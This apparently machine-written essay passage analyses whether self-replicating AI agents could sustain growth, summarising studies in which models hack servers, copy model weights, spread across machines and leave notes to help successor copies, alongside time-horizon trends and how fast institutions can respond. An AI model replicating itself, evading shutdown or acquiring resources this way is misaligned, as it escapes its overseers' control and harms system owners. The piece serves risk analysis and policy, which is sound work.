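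An R below 1 doesn't guarantee safety either. If ten copies escape every week and R is 0.9, each escape leads to ten copies on average, counting the one that escaped, so in the long run about 100 copies start each week. This population would die out if the escapes stopped.

### When more copies make each one stronger

So far R has not depended on the number of copies. It could, if copies help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members try to take over computing resources and start further members. In each period an attempt succeeds with chance q, a success adds κ members on average for each one that tried, and a share μ of the population is lost. In the terms used here,

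R = κ × q / μ

Without cooperation, doubling the population doubles both gains and losses, so its size makes no difference to R. With cooperation, all N members work on a joint attempt, and its chance of success replaces q:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the chance of success for a test group of N₀ members, and β measures how much additional members help. In one example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to sustain itself, so R is 0.5. With β = 0.035, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Yet R reaches 1 at about 463 members, and the same formula gives 1.4 at 10,000. A developer who tested 16 agents would expect any population to die out, although 500 agents running the same model could keep growing.

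Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It would produce a threshold that neither log-loss nor a test of a single agent could reveal. But the numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current agents are near such a threshold. They also assume that there are always enough machines and that larger groups are no easier to detect, both of which favour growth. They are more convincing when they point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on hacking-related tasks cover at most 16 agents.

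### From copying a file to breaking into a server

As *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, a language model cannot normally read its own parameters. But an agent with access to a computer's files can copy the file containing its parameters and start the copy. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents built on public models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves, and warned of "an uncontrolled population of AIs". The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), emphasised that the agents had completed the whole process, whereas earlier tests had covered only parts of it.

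The main weakness of these claims is that the agents didn't have to obtain a computer. The Palisade paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), notes that a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time in the follow-up, but had direct access to the target machine. Copying a large file and starting a program is a necessary part of replication, and is easy to practise in a laboratory.

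The AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, covers more of the process but tests each part separately. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best score that any model achieved at each stage in the third quarter of 2025:

| Stage | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtain a model's parameters | 80% |
| Obtain computing power | 84% |
| Install a copy on it | 46% |
| Keep access to it | 70% |

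If one model had all four scores and the stages were independent, it would complete all of them about 22% of the time. Like other estimates from milestones, this could be much too high or much too low. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate or would try to.

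METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024. Air and colleagues summarise its analysis as saying that the threat comes from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. These abilities correspond to the two halves of R, since resources let a copy start others sooner and evading shutdown lets it last longer.

Air and colleagues combined hacking and copying in one test. Each model had to break into a server, transfer a language model's parameters to it and get the copied model to answer questions. The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused:

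| Model | Took full control of the server | Transferred the parameters | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (public) | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Only Qwen copied itself, because the Claude models have no access to their own parameters and installed a Qwen model instead. For Claude, the hardest stage was at first transferring the model and later getting the copy to run. Hacking scores were at or near their maximum throughout, so a tester who measured only hacking would have seen no progress while complete successes rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

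Copies could also make further copies. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. But they had directed each copy to its next target, which had one simple flaw and no defences. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck on the open internet to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and have suitable chips.

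As these scores rose, two leading companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but dropped it as a trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

### Worms that work out their own attacks

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Ordinary worms rely on a fixed set of flaws, so people can stop them by fixing those flaws. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that uses a public language model to plan a new attack for each machine. They released it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. On average, it gained high-level access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20, over about five generations. It also exploited three flaws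 that became public only after the model's training ended, so fixing a known list of flaws might not stop it.

Most of the machines it broke into therefore became hosts, and replication was not the main obstacle on this network. But many of the copies were not self-sufficient, because only machines with powerful graphics chips ran the language model and the rest sent queries to them. Defenders who found the machines running the model could disable several copies at once.

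Anthropic investigated whether AI copies could run on cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of device. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger public model, reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

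Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, replied that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote. This is a good objection to treating the result as a forecast of real-world spread, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between models, since the small ones failed under the same favourable conditions.

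Later generations of copies can also do better than earlier ones, even when the model stays the same. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for their successors, the success rate for setting up a copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A population could therefore start with R below 1 and have R rise above 1 before it died out.

### Has anyone measured R?

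Nobody appears to have published an estimate of R for AI models that copy themselves onto other people's computers, but two papers give related figures. *SOCK* (2025) gives models an "R-score", but this is their score on a set of replication tasks. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects a reproduction number between 2.0 and 4.2 for an attack that spreads between agents already running. It assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle and multiplies this by the chance of infection. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) instead counts contacts over an infection's whole lifetime. If 5% of infections end in each cycle, as *AgentWorm* assumes, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and this definition would give values between 40 and 84.

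Researchers can't work out R from the size of a finished outbreak either. The worm that Guan and colleagues built made about 20 copies, so, including the original, each copy started about 0.95 others on average (20 ÷ 21). Any outbreak that ends gives an average just below 1, because every copy except the first has exactly one parent. To estimate R, researchers have to count the offspring of early copies, before targets run out.

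Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double every few days, but R also depends on how long each copy lasts. If copies are made and lost at steady rates, doubling every three days means an R of about 1.7 if copies last three days on average, and about 8 if they last thirty. To stop the growth, defenders would have to shut copies down less than twice as fast in the first case and about eight times as fast in the second.

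At Qwen3.6-27B's laboratory success rate of 33%, a copy would have to try three machines as easy as those in the laboratory before it was shut down for R to reach 1. At a rate of 6%, it would have to try 17. To estimate R on the real internet, someone would also need to know how many suitable machines a copy could find, how often it could get into them, and how long it would last.

### A population that nobody can switch off

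A population of AI copies can have R above 1 without causing a catastrophe. In 2017 the NotPetya worm caused over $10 billion in damage but threatened human control only of the computers it reached. Small models on television boxes would run slowly, and defenders would have much stronger models. The harm the copies did would depend on their goals, their skill and the computing power they could gather, none of which changes abruptly at R = 1.

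Once AI copies can sustain themselves, people can no longer count on them dying out, and a spread-out population can't be shut down from one place. The population may also become more dangerous without any new escape. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded a public model instead of copying the one it had, and a surviving copy could do the same whenever somebody released a better one.

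## Is continuous progress still too sudden for institutions?

Progress can be continuous and still outrun the people who have to respond to it. If someone discovered 20 AI copies that doubled in number every three days, there would be a million of them 47 days later. No single day would bring a jump, but a government that needed a year to act would be far too late. Whether a change is sudden therefore depends partly on the responder, and one way to measure this is

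warning ratio = time from the first clear warning to the danger threshold / time needed to act

A ratio below 1 means the danger arrives before the response. If the danger threshold is a million copies, the ratio is nearly 7 for a company that could shut them down within a week and 0.13 for the government. The time needed to act includes understanding the warning and agreeing on a response, which can take longer than carrying it out.

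### A slow takeoff may not be slow

People who study AI risk call the period in which AI transforms the world a takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it would be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already change the economy and military power a great deal. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

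"Slow" here means that the world economy grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. The European Union took more than four years to get from proposing its AI Act to applying the Act's rules for general-purpose models. If it had proposed the Act at the start of a four-year doubling, the economy would have doubled before those rules applied. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" makes people think they have longer to wait, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

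Economic growth is also a poor measure of how close some dangers are. A model could become good enough at hacking to cause a disaster long before anyone noticed a change in world output. METR's time horizons measure ability more directly.

### How METR estimates time horizons

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete.

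In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and the long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. On a new set of harder tasks, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when models reach a given horizon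 by about four months.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Work that requires judgement is even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

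### From 10% to 90% success

METR's curve makes it possible to estimate how long models take to go from rarely completing tasks of a given length to usually completing them. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate, which can be rearranged as

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two published horizons are enough to find β. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, so β is about 0.81.

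To go from 10% to 90%, the odds of success have to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, which is an 81-fold increase. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β), or about 220. That is 7.8 doublings, and at 3.6 months each they take 28 months. For tasks that take a person ten hours, the calculation gives:

| Success on ten-hour tasks | 50% horizon required | Months since 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 minutes | 0 |
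| 20% | 1.8 hours | 5 |
| 50% | 10 hours | 14 |
| 80% | 55 hours | 23 |
| 90% | 148 hours | 28 |

The result rests on five assumptions:

1. Success depends on task length in the way the formula describes, even at 10% and 90%.
2. Later models have the same β as GPT-5.
3. The horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, without speeding up or slowing down.
4. The tasks resemble METR's, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check.
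5. The success rate is an average over many tasks of the same length.

The first assumption is doubtful. METR warns that its 80% horizons are not independent of its 50% horizons, because it fits one two-parameter curve to all the data. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that 2 to 30 minute range, so 28 months is probably somewhat too long for longer tasks. The second assumption matters more. If the 50% horizon were only three times the 80% horizon, the rise would take 18 months, and if it were ten times, 38 months.

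The fifth assumption matters most for danger, because an attacker may need only one task to become feasible. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. By the formula, average success takes about nine months to rise from one third to two thirds. If models master tasks in roughly the same order, they might take about that long to go from always failing at a given task to always succeeding at it.

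In Anthropic's Firefox tests, the rate of full success rose from under 1% to over 70% in two months, rather than the roughly three years the formula predicts. All the attempts targeted similar flaws in one program, so they were closer to a single task than to a broad sample.

### How quickly can people act?

The fastest response is automatic. According to OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages frontier risk, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Fixing the cause takes longer, and OpenAI took 11 days to resume training after a model reached the live internet in September 2026.

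Outside testers need weeks to evaluate a model. METR's time-horizon evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, and METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for its assessment. Publishing the results can take longer. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, including that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but they did not appear until 9 November.

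In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Companies' safety frameworks have used longer intervals between tests. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six that year.

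Legislation is the slowest response. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. The table gives the warning ratio for each response if the warning lasts 28 months (as for a broad class of tasks), nine months (as for a single task) or two months (as in the Firefox tests).

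| Response | Time needed | 28 months' warning | 9 months' warning | 2 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | 35 seconds | 2 million | 700,000 | 150,000 |
| Repair and restart of training | 11 days | 77 | 25 | 5.5 |
| Government examination before release | 30 days | 28 | 9 | 2 |
| Next scheduled safety test | up to 6 months | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| New law, from proposal to application | 51 months | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

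A developer can therefore respond to the same smooth curve many times, while a legislature that starts at the first warning finishes too late in every column. A high ratio doesn't guarantee success, though. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic system gives the order, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. A halt also works only on computers the company controls.

Long test intervals can also delay the warning itself. If a company tested only every six months, a two-month rise would have a one-in-three chance of including a test. Testing every new model before release reduces this delay, but an internal model can be dangerous before anyone decides to release it.

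### When AI speeds up AI research

All these warnings get shorter if progress accelerates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

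In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in work, so researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra puts the multiple currently needed at about ten, because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

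METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller figure from a controlled pilot. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot addressed a narrower question, since it covered a single task and compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

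If the doubling time of horizons halved again, to 1.8 months, the rise would take 14 months instead of 28. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the rise would take about 20 months. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a white paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. In one of the paper's scenarios, a year's worth of advances happens within weeks. If a year's progress took four weeks, the 28 months would shrink to about two, and only the first three responses in the table would still be in time.

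The paper treats such an explosion as far from certain, since shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. Davidson (2026) takes a similar view in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks that Anthropic's acceleration rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still hold it back later.

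Faster AI could also speed up the response. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* therefore proposes measuring the time available by how much useful safety work people can do in it, rather than in months or years. If AI made safety researchers ten times as productive, they could do ten months' work in one. A parliament would gain much less, because it spends most of its time on negotiation, consultation and votes.

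### Acting on an expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

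A threshold that includes expectations can save a lot of time. METR's estimate draws on a year of accelerated progress, and if progress doubles in speed, a company that waits a year for proof makes two years' worth of progress. But it is unclear how early Anthropic was. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. Declaring that a threshold has been met also gives people more time only if it leads to protective measures.

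Forecasts can also be wrong in either direction. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although it came from a different set of tasks.

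### Why there may be more time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will change society slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and widespread adoption. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and especially slowly in hospitals and other places where mistakes can be fatal. If they are right, even a sudden advance in the laboratory would change the world gradually, and governments could concentrate on making society more resilient.

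Evidence from November 2026 supports part of this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI's work met its standard for its own employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their companies' models. At 80% success, the time horizons implied by the benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in real use at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If both grew at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that real horizons are also growing more slowly, in which case the delay would keep growing. But an 80% standard is hard to meet on real work, because no model can reach it if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible or unclear.

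Slow adoption helps more with some dangers than with others. It should give plenty of warning of a gradual loss of human influence, which requires many institutions to hand over their work. It gives much less warning of cyberattacks, because a criminal can use a new model without retraining staff or asking a regulator. Slow adoption can even help the attacker, since a hospital that takes six months to install a fix stays exposed until then. AI companies also use their strongest models in their own research before anyone else has them.

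Dangerous skills may also be among the faster-growing ones. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Hacking is similar, because a program can check whether a break-in has worked. Success at persuading people or running a secret organisation for years can't be checked automatically in this way, so plans that depend on these skills may take longer to become feasible.

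Institutions can also gain time by settling rules and powers before a warning comes. The AI Act took 51 months, most of which went on deciding what the rules should be, but a regulator that already has powers can act much sooner. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. However, rules written in advance may not cover later developments. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

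A rule tied to a test result avoids some of this problem, because legislators can write it without knowing which model will reach that result. For example, they could require extra safeguards once any model succeeds at 10% of a class of simulated attacks. If METR's curve held for very low success rates, which is doubtful, lowering the limit to 1% would add about 15 months of warning. But testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate, and companies would pay for safeguards for longer before the danger arrived, or unnecessarily if it never did.
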